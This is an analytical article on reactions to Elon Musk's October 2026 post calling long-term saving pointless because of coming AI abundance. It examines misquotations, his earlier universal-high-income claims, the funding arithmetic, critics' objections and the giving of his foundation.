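# Reactions to Elon Musk's October 2026 post calling saving money pointless

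## What Musk wrote on 29 October 2026

Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which merged in February 2026 with xAI, his artificial intelligence company. On 29 October 2026 he wrote on X, his social network, that saving money for the distant future is pointless because superintelligent AI will bring abundance. He had made much the same prediction several times since December 2025. Much of the dispute over the post concerned words that Musk never wrote. Within hours a critic was calling him a hypocrite. Others brought up his time as a cost-cutter in the US government, and personal finance writers told their readers to keep saving.

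### The exchange

Musk's post was a reply to a joke. A user with the handle @battleangelviv had written of "justifying each of my questionable financial decisions" with the thought that a future of abundance is coming. The user added, "Don't be like, totally reckless", but said most of it would not matter in a few years anyway. Musk replied in one sentence: "Saving money for the distant future is pointless with the advent of super intelligent ..." Dellinger (2026), in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions*, quoted both posts for the technology site Gizmodo. Several other reporters quoted only Musk's reply.

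Musk replied at about 2:05 a.m. New York time on 29 October, a little over two and a half hours after the joke was posted. These times come from the number at the end of each post's web address, which X bases partly on the time of posting. *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars* (Landymore, 2026), a piece for the news site Futurism, dated the reply less exactly, to early Thursday morning.

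Musk kept the premise of @battleangelviv's joke but changed the subject from careless spending over the next few years to long-term saving. He also left out the caution against recklessness and replaced "most of it won't matter" with "pointless".

Musk himself was probably not joking. Fortune (2026) reported that in January he had told podcast listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". Antipov (2026), in *Маск похоронил накопления на пенсию. Через десять лет деньги могут потерять смысл* ("Musk has buried saving for a pension. In ten years money may lose its meaning"), took the post as a continuation of a long-range forecast rather than practical advice to stop saving now. That reading is more likely, though Musk did little to make it clear. He called something people do every month "pointless", so it is understandable if those with pension accounts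 took the post as advice.

The post had more than 2.8 million views and 4,000 comments after one day, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. One user told Musk that he could talk this way because he had money. Another, a former high-school teacher, asked him to stop because children would hear only that they need not work hard. InternetUA's *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026) noted on 2 November that Musk had not explained his position in any detail, and the journalists who covered the post filled in the argument from his older interviews.

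### The words "distant future"

Musk's claim is only about saving for the distant future, so it applies to a 30-year-old paying into a pension but not to someone keeping three months' wages for emergencies or saving for a house deposit. Whether it applies to a 60-year-old depends on when the "distant" future begins. Musk did not specify this, but his January remark about 10 or 20 years gives a rough idea.

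Most headline writers dropped the qualifier. In Landymore's headline, Musk calls saving money pointless, and in Dellinger's he advises people not to save money. PCWPlus' Hungarian headline, *Elon Musk szerint teljesen felesleges félrerakni a pénzünket*, means that, according to Musk, putting our money aside is completely unnecessary. Finance.ua's Ukrainian headline, *Ілон Маск радить не заощаджувати гроші, бо це «безглуздо»*, means that Musk advises against saving money because it is "senseless". Pavithran, in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, quoted the full sentence in the text, but the headline at Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, puts "Saving money is pointless" in quotation marks, as if Musk had written those four words in a row. The VnExpress headline keeps "future" but drops "distant", which the article includes.

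Other editors replaced the qualifier with their own word. *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion* (Terzo, 2026), an article for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., uses "retirement" in its headline, and InternetUA uses "old age". The swap makes little difference for the 30-year-old worker, but it changes the meaning for a 63-year-old, because Musk's sentence does not clearly apply to a retirement that close.

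Another error favoured Musk. The summary under the headline of IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026) says he acknowledged that the prediction is conditional, but the post states no condition. The condition comes from the January podcast, in a passage Pavithran quoted, where Musk said retirement saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true".

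Musk did not say when the abundance would arrive, how it would come about or who would receive it. He did not distinguish cash in a bank from shares in a company, though the two might fare very differently in an economy run by machines. He also did not mention that AI might go badly. VnExpress compared his post with the case of Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares stopped paying into a retirement account about a decade ago for the opposite reason. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity will no longer exist in ten years.

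### Four terms

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. In an interview with *The Economist*, which Pavithran summarised, Musk predicted that AI could go further and surpass the combined intelligence of humanity within around five years.

Musk uses "abundance" to mean a future in which AI and robots make goods and services so cheap that scarcity hardly matters. Fortune (2026) reported that he has cited Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as an inspiration. The novels depict a world with superintelligent machines, where scarcity and ordinary jobs no longer exist.

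A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone that is large enough for basic needs. Musk talks instead of a universal high income, a payment to everyone large enough for a high standard of living, which AI and robots would make possible. Reporters sometimes confuse the two. Terzo, for example, described universal high income as covering everyone's basic needs. The difference matters to savers because someone saving to live well at 75 would still have a reason to save if the state promised only food and rent.

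### The steps behind the claim

Musk's one sentence rests on a chain of four steps, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. Superintelligence arrives.
2. AI and robots make goods and services very cheap.
3. Everyone gets access to those goods and services, including people who own none of the machines.
4. All of this happens before today's savers need their money.

Antipov pieced together Musk's reasoning for the early part of the chain from Musk's interviews. Musk treats an economy as only the production of goods and services. In his account, software takes over intellectual work, and very large numbers of humanoid robots automate physical work. Output then rises towards the point where machines produce more than people could consume. Money is a way of sharing out scarce things, so it loses its purpose as scarcity fades.

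Musk expects deflation, a lasting fall in the general level of prices, because output would grow faster than the supply of money. A thousand dollars in a drawer would buy more each year, not less as it does under inflation. In his account, saving would be pointless only in the sense that nobody would need the money.

But prices will not fall equally for everything. Even if robots build the houses, they cannot make more land in the middle of a city, and a retired person who rents there will still have to pay for that land. Pavithran listed land and energy among the resources that someone would still have to manage, and asked who will own the machines.

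Cheap production would not guarantee that everyone could get the goods, and Musk did not address access in his sentence. If machines did most of the work and a small group owned them, people without wages would have nothing to buy the cheap goods with, and savings would matter more than they do now. Musk's answer is the universal high income. In April, according to Pavithran, he called payments from the federal government the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He has also argued that governments could make such payments without much inflation, since the extra output would absorb the extra money. It remains unclear how a government would raise the funds, set the amount and distribute it, and these are political decisions that better robots would not settle.

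Timing is the step that varies most from person to person. Antipov reported that in the summer Musk named 2036 as the year by which money would stop playing a noticeable role. If that date is right, a woman of 60 who plans to retire at 67 will stop work in 2033 and need something to live on for the three years in between. For a man of 30, the forecast could be 25 years late and still come true before his pension begins. According to Terzo, Musk has also said that the transition could be "bumpy", and savings are one of the things people rely on in difficult periods.

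A person can accept any one of these four steps and still doubt that all of them will happen. If each step has an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is about 41 percent. Many of Musk's critics agreed with much of what he said about AI but disagreed with him about access or timing.

### How rich Musk was that week

Nearly every critic mentioned Musk's fortune alongside his advice, but their figures differed. *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (IBTimes UK, 2 November 2026) gives the lowest. Landymore put his fortune well past $900 billion and called him a "sometimes-trillionaire", while Dellinger called him a trillionaire. The most useful figure for the days around the post is $916.8 billion, which VnExpress took from *Forbes*.

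Musk's net worth, the estimated value of what he owns minus his debts, moves with the market because his assets are mostly company shares. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk just lost his trillionaire status again after three days*, reported that Musk holds around 4.76 billion SpaceX shares, so a one-dollar change in the share price adds or removes nearly $5 billion. Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune fell from $1.05 trillion to $987 billion within a few days in early October. The *Forbes* and IBTimes UK figures differ by $48 billion, which a fall of about ten dollars in SpaceX's share price would account for.

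The trackers also treat Musk's restricted stock differently. He cannot freely sell these shares, and some have yet to vest, meaning they are not fully his until he meets certain conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that in June *Forbes* estimated his wealth at $962 billion after excluding $116 billion of restricted Tesla stock. If *Forbes* had included those shares, its list would have shown him as a trillionaire at the time.

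Some writers used old estimates of Musk's wealth. Terzo's article of 29 October said Bloomberg had "recently" estimated it at $924 billion, but linked to a newsletter of 11 July. The label "trillionaire" was also out of date. Musk's wealth first passed $1 trillion on 12 June, when SpaceX shares began trading, and has since crossed that mark in both directions. Тюлюбаева (2026) reported in *Илон Маск вновь перестал быть триллионером* that *Forbes* had him below it again on 13 October, about two weeks before the post. He was still below it in mid-November, when, according to the financial site SmartAsset, *Forbes* estimated his wealth at roughly $913 billion and Bloomberg at about $893 billion.

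The comparison Musk's critics were making still holds, since he would be as safe from a poor old age with $868 billion as with $1 trillion. But the need to sell shares first does limit how much he could give away immediately.

### The main reactions by date

- **29 October:** Terzo, shortly after noon in New York, sets the post against the average US Social Security pension of $2,095 a month. Landymore follows in the afternoon with the charge of hypocrisy.
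- **30 October:** Antipov, on the Russian site SecurityLab, lays out Musk's reasoning and reads the post as a forecast. IBTimes UK reports it as news. Dellinger holds Musk's record in government against him.
- **31 October:** VnExpress, PCWPlus and Pavithran carry the story to readers in Vietnam, Hungary and the Gulf.
- **2 November:** IBTimes UK reports that seven financial and technology experts warn workers to keep planning for retirement. Antipov had already mentioned seven specialists with the same advice, whom *Business Insider* had questioned after earlier statements by Musk, before this post. InternetUA reports the post in Ukrainian.
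- **29 November:** Varghese, in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, argues in Gulf News that cheaper services can help, but that what happens to people's pay and their biggest bills matters more.

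## Earlier versions of the claim and the first objections, December 2025 to September 2026

When Musk wrote the October post, he had been telling people for ten months that they did not need to save. On 17 December 2025 he told a hedge-fund billionaire that there would be "no need to save money". The next day a US senator asked him how people who lost their jobs to machines would eat. Most later objections were versions of the senator's question, and Musk's answer to it changed several times.

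### From children's savings accounts to federal cheques

Musk was using the phrase "universal high income" before he made his claim about saving. He used it in 2023 in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone*). He used it again in 2024 at Viva Technology, a trade fair in Paris, without explaining how such a system would work (Fortune, 2026). By the start of December 2025 he was also predicting deflation (Fortune, 2025).

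Musk brought saving into the claim when discussing the Trump accounts, a US programme in which the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife had pledged $6.25 billion. Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, then announced that he and his wife would add $250 to the accounts of about 300,000 children. In a reply to Dalio on X, Musk called the Dells' money "certainly a nice gesture" but wrote that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money", because there would be "universal high income". Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says there will be 'no poverty' in the future*, took this to mean that Dalio's pledge was redundant too.

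Musk gave no date in that reply. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, noted that he had told a podcast a month earlier that work would be optional in "less than 20 years". A child born that December turns 18 in 2043, near the end of that period. If Musk's forecast were even a few years late, the child would reach adulthood with ordinary bills, and the account would help pay them.

In January 2026 he moved from children to people planning their retirement. The remark about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" comes from *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He was giving advice then, at least, since Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* quoted him introducing the remark with "One side recommendation I have is".

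On the podcast, Musk promised something vaguer than a payment, a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He also said that social unrest might come with the high income, because people whose jobs no longer mattered could lose their sense of purpose.

On 17 April, Musk gave the government a role in the plan. He wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He said this would not cause inflation because machine output would grow "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses* reported that he pinned the post to the top of his account. The post drew more than 32 million views within hours, according to The Washington Times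 (2026). That was over ten times as many as the October post had after a day.

Within days Musk went further, arguing that if machines raised output, the government would have to issue dollars to people or face "massive disinflation". Dramé (2026) took up the remark in *What Would Henry George Say?* for the Henry George School, which teaches the ideas of George, a nineteenth-century economist who wrote about land. In this version of Musk's claim, the payments would replace lost wages and also keep prices from collapsing as cheap goods became plentiful.

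### *The Economist* and the White House

Musk gave his longest account of the idea in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, which the magazine released on 23 July. She asked how his companies would make money in ten years' time. "Money won't matter in 2036", he answered, according to a transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He gave his usual reason, that machines would by then have made goods and services plentiful, though a pandemic or a world war could prevent this. A moment later he conceded, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure", a remark that hardly any of the October coverage mentioned.

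Beddoes then asked what people who lost their jobs would live on, and whether supporting them would take massive redistribution from people like him. Musk said the Treasury should "just simply issue people checks". She asked where the revenue would come from, saying that simply issuing cheques causes inflation. He replied that the government could create the money, and that prices would still fall as long as output grew faster.

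On 27 September, *Moskovsky Komsomolets* reported an interview with the Chinese broadcaster CGTN in which Musk said that machines would soon make enough to satisfy almost any human want and that nobody would have to work to cover basic needs. Two days later, standing beside President Donald Trump outside the West Wing, he told reporters that the most likely outcome was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income. He said robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world "better medical care than anyone here, including me".

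*"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) records an exchange in which a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," and Musk replied, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed." He then talked about the office buildings once full of people who calculated bank interest by hand, work that nobody wants back.

That comparison fits badly with what he had told Beddoes. The clerks who lost their work to computers could look for jobs that computers could not do. In July Musk had said that AI would be able to do any job better than any person, which would leave future clerks without that option. It is hard to see how he can believe for long both that jobs will change as they always have and that machines will do everything better. Hilotin's report suggests that human labour might stay in demand during the transition, which could reconcile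 the two claims. But people would then still be living on wages, and a prudent worker would save some of that income.

### What changed between the statements

In January Musk spoke of 10 or 20 years. In July he chose 2036, the near end of that range. In the October post he wrote only "the distant future", which is safer for him but less useful to anyone deciding how much to put into a pension. Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026), a summary the Italian newspaper produced with its own AI, advised readers not to take 2036 literally because Musk often gets his timelines wrong. That may be fair to him as an engineer, but a saver needs the date to be about right. Someone who stops saving at 50 because they expect money to lose its meaning by the time they are 60 will be in difficulty if it happens when they are 75.

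The government's role changed more. In December and January Musk promised an income without saying who would pay it. In April he said the federal government would pay, and in July he again named the Treasury, this time with newly created money. The October post dropped the cheques and kept only the prediction of abundance. The April and July versions conflict in one respect, because a cheque is useful only while money buys things, and nobody will need one if money does not matter. The obvious way to reconcile them is to treat the cheques as temporary support until 2036, with money gradually losing its importance afterwards. But Congress has not created these payments, and a worker without savings would be relying on them.

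### Doubts about the abundance itself

Few of Musk's critics in this period disputed that AI would make many things cheaper, but the technology writer Lance Ulanoff did. In *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*, which TechRadar published five days after the interview, he argued that resources and energy are limited, that AI itself uses vast amounts of electricity and water, and that it cannot change how people get goods and services.

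The energy objection is weaker than it looks. In the interview, Musk had named electricity as the main constraint on AI, and he plans to get round it by putting data centres in orbit, where they would run on sunlight. That plan may fail, but abundance in Musk's sense requires only enough energy to make the things people want very cheap, not an unlimited supply, and robots that can build cars could presumably build power stations. Musk did invite the objection by talking of a "quasi-infinite economy".

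Ulanoff also made a simpler and stronger point, that people are homeless in New York, one of the richest cities in the world. More production would not obviously help them, because they already lack access to the wealth around them.

### Who gets a share of the output

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had made the same point to Musk in a video on 18 December. He said he was delighted to hear about the coming utopia, then asked about young people who cannot find entry-level jobs: "when are they going to get the free housing you talk about?" He also asked when factory workers replaced by robots would start getting free healthcare, and how a nurse who loses her job would feed her children. He doubted that Musk's political allies would pay for any of it, since Trump, whom Musk had spent more than $270 million helping to elect, was cutting health and food programmes.

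These questions rest on a general argument about distribution. Most people have a claim on what the economy produces because somebody pays them to help produce it. If a machine can do the work better for less money, they lose both the wage and the claim. The economy may produce far more, but the output belongs to whoever owns the machine, and abundance alone doesn't give former workers a right to any of it. They get a share only if they own part of the machine, the state taxes its owner, or somebody gives them money.

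Musk's conclusion depends on the universal high income arriving, because falling prices alone would not support a person with no income. If AI cut the cost of a decent life by 90 percent, from $40,000 a year to $4,000, that person would still need $4,000 a year. Savings of $40,000 would then last ten years instead of one.

American healthcare, Musk's own example at the White House, shows that a country can produce a great deal of something without everyone having access to it. Stanciuc put US healthcare spending in 2024 at $14,775 a person, nearly double what similarly wealthy countries spend, and noted that some 26.7 million Americans went without health insurance for all of last year. Superintelligence might help many of those people by making treatment cheaper, but it would not by itself determine who is covered.

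Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who has invested heavily in AI, accepts nearly everything Musk says about the technology. He responded to the *Economist* interview by offering to "modify" the prediction, saying money would be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, traced the caveat to a 2024 essay in which Khosla warned of a world where "a small elite thrives while the rest face economic instability". Khosla argues that earlier inventions such as the microprocessor made human brainpower more useful, whereas AI replaces it.

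Khosla described the danger in terms of averages and medians. Suppose a town has ten people who each earn $50,000, and one of them buys robots that do everyone's work. If that person then makes $2 million a year and the other nine earn nothing, the average income quadruples to $200,000, while the median, the income of the person in the middle, falls to zero. Abundance in Musk's sense describes the average. Khosla wants governments to make sure the median rises too, and thinks a universal basic income may be the best way to do it. His warning is more credible because his stake in AI gives him reason to praise it.

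### Three ways to pay for it

Beddoes asked Musk about each of the possible routes. On ownership, she asked about a fund that would give ordinary Americans shares, and said that some people see the Trump accounts as a way to do this. Musk said that one reason he had taken SpaceX public was to let the public own part of it. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy the stock, but they have to buy it with money they have not spent. Musk's answer to how the public will share in the gains therefore requires the public to save, which is close to what financial advisers would tell their readers in November. The Trump accounts, which he had called needless in December, are among the few existing schemes that could spread such shares to children whose parents have nothing to invest.

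Musk guessed that he would pay "many trillions in tax" and said he was fine with that. He estimated that income tax would take nearly half of what he earns from stock options, and that estate tax would take roughly half of the rest when he dies. But when Beddoes asked whether he should pay more to fund payments to others, he replied that he had already paid more tax than any human in history. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* credited him with suggesting that large-scale redistribution may be necessary, which is a generous reading of those answers.

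Taxing people like Musk would not be enough either. Sanders and the congressman Ro Khanna have proposed an annual tax of 5 percent on American billionaires. By their count, there are 938, who together own $8.2 trillion. Gioino (2026), in *Taxing all 938 billionaires at 100%*, reported that the first year's revenue is meant to give a single $3,000 cheque to each person in a household earning $150,000 or less, about 74 percent of the country. The tax would raise $410 billion a year and the cheques would cost roughly $750 billion, so one year's revenue would cover little more than half of them.

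A high income costs far more than that. Paying $50,000 a year to each of some 270 million American adults would take about $13.5 trillion a year, nearly twice what the federal government now spends on everything. If the state seized the fortunes of every American billionaire and could sell it all at today's prices, the money would cover about seven months of payments. Musk has long said that taxing billionaires cannot fix the national debt, and it cannot fund a universal high income for the same reason, so the income has to come from output that does not exist yet.

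That leaves newly created money, and here Musk's critics were sometimes too quick. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* treated his reply about inflation as part of a general collapse. As arithmetic the reply is sound. In the textbook relation, the price level equals the quantity of money times the speed at which it changes hands, divided by output:

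P = M × V / Q

If output rises by 1,000 percent, the figure Musk used, it becomes eleven times as large. If the government meanwhile makes the money supply five times as large and money changes hands as often as before, prices fall to five elevenths of their old level. Beddoes granted that Musk might well be right about this.

The trouble is that people will need the cheques when they lose their jobs, which may be years before output has grown elevenfold. The broad US money supply is roughly $23 trillion, so creating $13.5 trillion in a single year would increase it by more than half. Output would have to grow by the same proportion that year to keep prices steady, and no large economy has ever come near that. *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, in the conservative American Spectator, objected to reducing prices to a simple ratio of money to goods. The ratio leaves out the timing and the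 fact that some of the new money would be spent on goods whose supply does not grow, such as land.

Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and economist who has argued for basic income for decades, reviewed the April plan in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2026). He welcomed the high payment but called the inflation claim "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". He argued that if recipients spend more, the government will eventually have to get wealthier people to spend less, and that a tax is the best tool for that. He also thought the new name was mostly branding, because a universal income of any size is "basic" in the sense that people can earn more on top of it.

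### Objections to the cheques

Brian Hamilton, who founded the financial software company Sageworks, objected to the payments themselves in a column of 2 May, Hamilton (2026), *Musk's 'universal high income' serves tech oligarchs more than workers*. He sees little evidence so far that AI is changing work faster than the Industrial Revolution did. He argues that if the government had paid people to stay at home when factories were spreading, they would have waited for the next handout instead of learning new skills. He also suspects that the cheques are meant to soften public resistance to automation, which would suit the companies selling it. If those companies take away people's jobs, he writes, they should pay "from your own pocket, not my pocket".

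Some evidence counts against Hamilton's worry about initiative. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, counted 163 basic income pilots in the United States and reported that participants generally went on working. But those payments were modest and temporary, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a generous income for life. Hamilton also assumes that there are new jobs to learn skills for, which Musk denies. His last point is harder to dismiss. He fears a country where a few oligarchs decide "at their own discretion" what everyone else receives. A payment set by law would be better protected than a gift, but under Musk's plan taxpayers or holders of dollars would bear the cost while the owners of the machines kept the profits.

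Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the *Financial Times* in January that "some sort of UBI" and lifelong retraining would be needed to ease the effects of industries disappearing. He had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to fund the payments. He feared that AI "just embeds inequality" and enriches a very small group who control the capital. Stockwood was not responding to Musk, but Rogelberg connected their remarks. The support Stockwood had in mind for displaced workers was far less than the income Musk promises, so people would still have a reason to save if a government adopted it.

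The economist Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania, also quoted by Rogelberg, worried that once the winners know they have won, they may ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" People can agree more easily to share the gains while nobody knows who will get them. She thought a tax on firms that profit from AI would have the side benefit of slowing adoption, which would give workers time to find other jobs.

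The best reply to all of this is that abundance makes it easier to be generous. Michael Saylor, the founder of the software company Strategy, pointed out that Henry VII had no dental crowns or X-rays, and that technology has since given ordinary people things no king could buy. If most voters lost their wages while output soared, they would have every reason to elect a government that paid them, and the owners could afford it. This argument may well turn out to be right.

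But Widerquist's figures suggest that abundance alone isn't enough, because people still have to vote to share it. He and the economist Jack Rossbach estimate that the cost of a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States has fallen from over 9 percent of GDP half a century ago to 2.67 percent today. On these numbers, the country could already afford to abolish poverty, but it has not done so.

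### Things that stay scarce

Saylor's own objection to Musk was that some goods would stay scarce even if every American received a generous cheque. "Everybody doesn't get a Hampton's house", he told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in August, referring to the seaside villages where rich New Yorkers spend the summer. He agreed that AI could make necessities very cheap or even free, but said people would then spend their money on whatever was still scarce, because "we're status-oriented animals". Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear*, reported his examples that some people would want a Porsche if everyone were given a car, and that New Yorkers pay $300 for a restaurant dinner although they could feed themselves on $3 a day.

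Saylor was talking about what economists call positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than other people, or on holding one of the limited places at the front of a queue. Some of his examples make the point better than others. Robots could build a Porsche for everyone who wants one, but it would then stop being special and people would look for another status symbol. The Hamptons don't have enough beach for everyone to own a beach house there, and no amount of production can put more than a tenth of the population in the top tenth.

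If 1,000 families want 100 houses by the sea, the 100 families who can bid most get them. If every family's income rose tenfold, the same 100 would outbid the rest at about ten times the price, and the other 900 would still go without. But under a universal high income, if machines had taken everyone's job and the state paid each family the same amount, differences in what families could bid would come from what they already owned instead of from wages. In Musk's future, savings would therefore matter more than they do today in deciding who gets goods like these, although someone who expected land prices to soar would not keep those savings in cash.

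The problem isn't limited to beach houses. A retired woman who wants to stay near her grandchildren or her hospital also has to compete for land in a particular place. Henry George, whose school took up Musk's April remarks, argued in the 1870s that landowners capture much of the gain from economic progress, because everyone needs somewhere to live and nobody can make more land. If the Treasury sends $1,000 a month to every tenant in a crowded city where nobody can build, the tenants will bid against each other for the same flats, and much of the money will go to their landlords.

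This may matter less than Saylor suggests. In a world of free food and excellent medicine, failing to get a house in the Hamptons would be a small loss. Most people save for retirement because they fear being poor, and the scarcity of status goods gives them no reason to fear that. Saylor also benefits if people believe that scarce things will keep their value, because Strategy's business centres on Bitcoin, which has a fixed supply limit.

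Demand for land in cities could also fall somewhat. Much of what people pay for a central address is for access to jobs, and if work became optional, they could take their cheque somewhere cheaper. That would help a tenant who is free to leave, but it would do little for the woman who wants to live near her grandchildren, unless the rest of the family moved too.

Musk recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels to Beddoes as the best picture of a future with AI. The citizens in these novels have no money, which Banks jokes about in *Look to Windward* (2000). When a famous composer's concert has too few seats, people start trading favours for tickets, and a character complains that they have reinvented money.

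## The charge of hypocrisy, 29 to 31 October

The most common complaint about the October post was that a man with more than $900 billion has no business telling other people not to save. Musk had faced the same complaint before. In December 2025 the cartoonist Scott Adams asked on X whether money would still have value when children with Trump accounts turned 18. Musk answered that "civilization will either be gone or AI/robotics will eliminate scarcity", and that money would not matter in either case. One user replied, "Says the guy with half a trillion," and the entertainment site Soap Central reported the comment.

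Terzo drew the contrast more gently on 29 October. The average Social Security cheque leaves a retired American about $1,892 a month after the standard Medicare premium. The contrast is more about risk than hypocrisy, because if Musk's forecast is wrong, the person living on that cheque will suffer and he won't. Four hours later, Landymore made the accusation outright in Futurism, calling the post a "feat of hypocrisy" as staggering as Musk's wealth.

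### A hundred million dollars a day

Landymore wrote that if Musk "blew $100 million everyday" for the next twenty years, he "still wouldn't even come close" to spending his whole fortune.

Spending $100 million a day comes to $36.5 billion a year, or $730 billion over twenty years. IBTimes UK put Musk's net worth at $868.5 billion that week, and *Forbes* put it at $916.8 billion. The twenty-year total is about 84 percent of the first figure and 80 percent of the second, which most people would consider close to his whole fortune. The money would run out after 25 years on the *Forbes* figure.

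The claim looks worse after tax, because Musk would have to sell shares to get the cash, and the top US federal rate on the gains from those sales is 23.8 percent. If nearly all of each sale counted as profit, he would need to sell about $48 billion of stock a year to have $36.5 billion to spend, and his fortune would run out in a little over 19 years.

But all of this assumes that the remaining shares never gain value. If they grew by 4 percent a year, the growth would cover $36.5 billion of untaxed spending, and Musk would end the twenty years about as rich as he began. Landymore's claim is therefore reasonable if the fortune keeps growing but wrong otherwise, and he didn't say which he assumed. VnExpress repeated the calculation with a weaker conclusion, that Musk would not manage to spend everything in twenty years. Before tax, that is correct even without growth.

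### The Musk Foundation

Landymore also called Musk "pretty miserly" compared with many other very rich people. *The Economist* had made this case at length two weeks before the post, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Elon Musk's foundation is opaque, miserly and self-serving* (2026).

The Musk Foundation is the fifth-largest private foundation in the United States, according to the Italian version of the same article, Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026) ("Elon Musk's false charity"). It is more than twice the size of the Rockefeller Foundation, and its website has 33 words.

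Landymore wrote that much of the foundation's "nearly $15 billion in assets" had gone to organisations with close ties to Musk. The figure matches the $14.7 billion listed in the foundation's tax filing for 2024, but the foundation still held that money and had not given it to anyone. From 2021 to 2024 it gave away only about $1.4 billion in total, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克捐了4亿美元，3.1亿进了自家* (2026) ("Musk gave $400 million, and $310 million went to his own"), a Chinese report that drew on Bloomberg.

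Landymore was right about where the gifts went. The largest recipient is a second Musk nonprofit, called The Foundation. Musk set it up to start a science and engineering school, and it may later become a university. The figures below come from Bloomberg Tax's *Musk's Foundation Sent Most of Its Millions to His Entities* (2024) for 2023, NDTV's *Elon Musk Donated $474 Million In 2024, Largely Towards Entities He Controls* for 2024, and 凤凰网 for 2025.

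| Year | Assets | Given away | Share of gifts to The Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.5 billion | $237 million | 58% |
| 2024 | $14.7 billion | $474 million | 78% |
| 2025 | about $16 billion | nearly $400 million | about 78% |

The last row became public only in November, after Landymore wrote. Tronco (2026) reported the new filing for Fortune in *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*, whose title refers to the time Musk puts into running the foundation. Most of the remaining gifts in 2025 went to the area around Memphis, where xAI has its data centres.

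A school can be a good cause, and paying for one is still giving money away. But Musk controls both the donor and the recipient, so outsiders can hardly tell when the money will reach any pupils.

### The $421 million shortfall

US law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5 percent of its assets each year. Landymore wrote that the Musk Foundation had fallen $421 million short of that minimum for 2023. He took this from a December 2024 *New York Times* story based on the foundation's tax filing. The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) also ran the story.

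The sum is too large to be one year's shortfall. Five percent of $9.5 billion is $475 million, and the foundation gave $237 million, so 2023 accounts for about $240 million at most. The rest was probably carried over from earlier years. An earlier *New York Times* story, which ran in *Deccan Herald*, reported that the foundation was already $234 million behind for 2022, the fourth-largest gap of any foundation in the country.

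A foundation that falls behind can legally make up the difference the following year, and it faces a penalty only if it doesn't. *The Economist* found that the Musk Foundation still had about $400 million to pay out at the end of 2024, and the foundation gave away nearly that much in 2025. If those gifts went towards the old requirement, most of the 2025 requirement, which must be near $750 million, was still unpaid when 2026 began. Landymore's figure was old and he misdescribed it, but the practice he complained about has continued.

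Musk's defence is that his companies do more for the world than charity could. He has a point, because Tesla pushed other carmakers towards electric cars in a way that no grant would have. That could explain never starting a foundation, but it doesn't excuse having one that gives its money away slowly. He could deduct his gifts to the foundation from his taxes, and in return the law requires the money to serve the public. He also signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, a public promise to give away most of his wealth during his life or in his will.

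Landymore added that Musk had agreed that charities are a "net negative" for the world. Internazionale reported that Musk had agreed with the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong that this is true of many charities, a milder view that plenty of generous donors share.

Landymore's last figure was the "some $300 million" that Musk put towards Trump's 2024 campaign. He rounded up, as other reports put the figure at more than $270 million. Musk's spending on this year's midterm elections supports Landymore's point better. A photo caption in La Nacion's *La filantropía de Elon Musk, bajo la lupa* (2026) ("Elon Musk's philanthropy under the magnifying glass") puts his gifts to Republicans in recent months at $275 million or more, while his foundation gave about $90 million in all of 2025 to charities other than The Foundation.

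### Replies on X and the press abroad

According to VnExpress, a user called The Data Lens told Musk that he could talk this way because he had money. A former teacher who posts as Wendy also objected, but her complaint did not depend on Musk's wealth.

VnExpress described the response as mixed, though neither of the users it quoted sided with Musk. @battleangelviv, whose joke Musk was answering, is the clearest example of someone who shared his premise.

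These reactions are weak evidence of what the public thinks. On the first day, the post drew only about one comment for every 700 views. People who reply to Musk are not typical of X users, let alone of people with pensions, and a reporter who picks two comments out of 4,000 will pick quotable ones.

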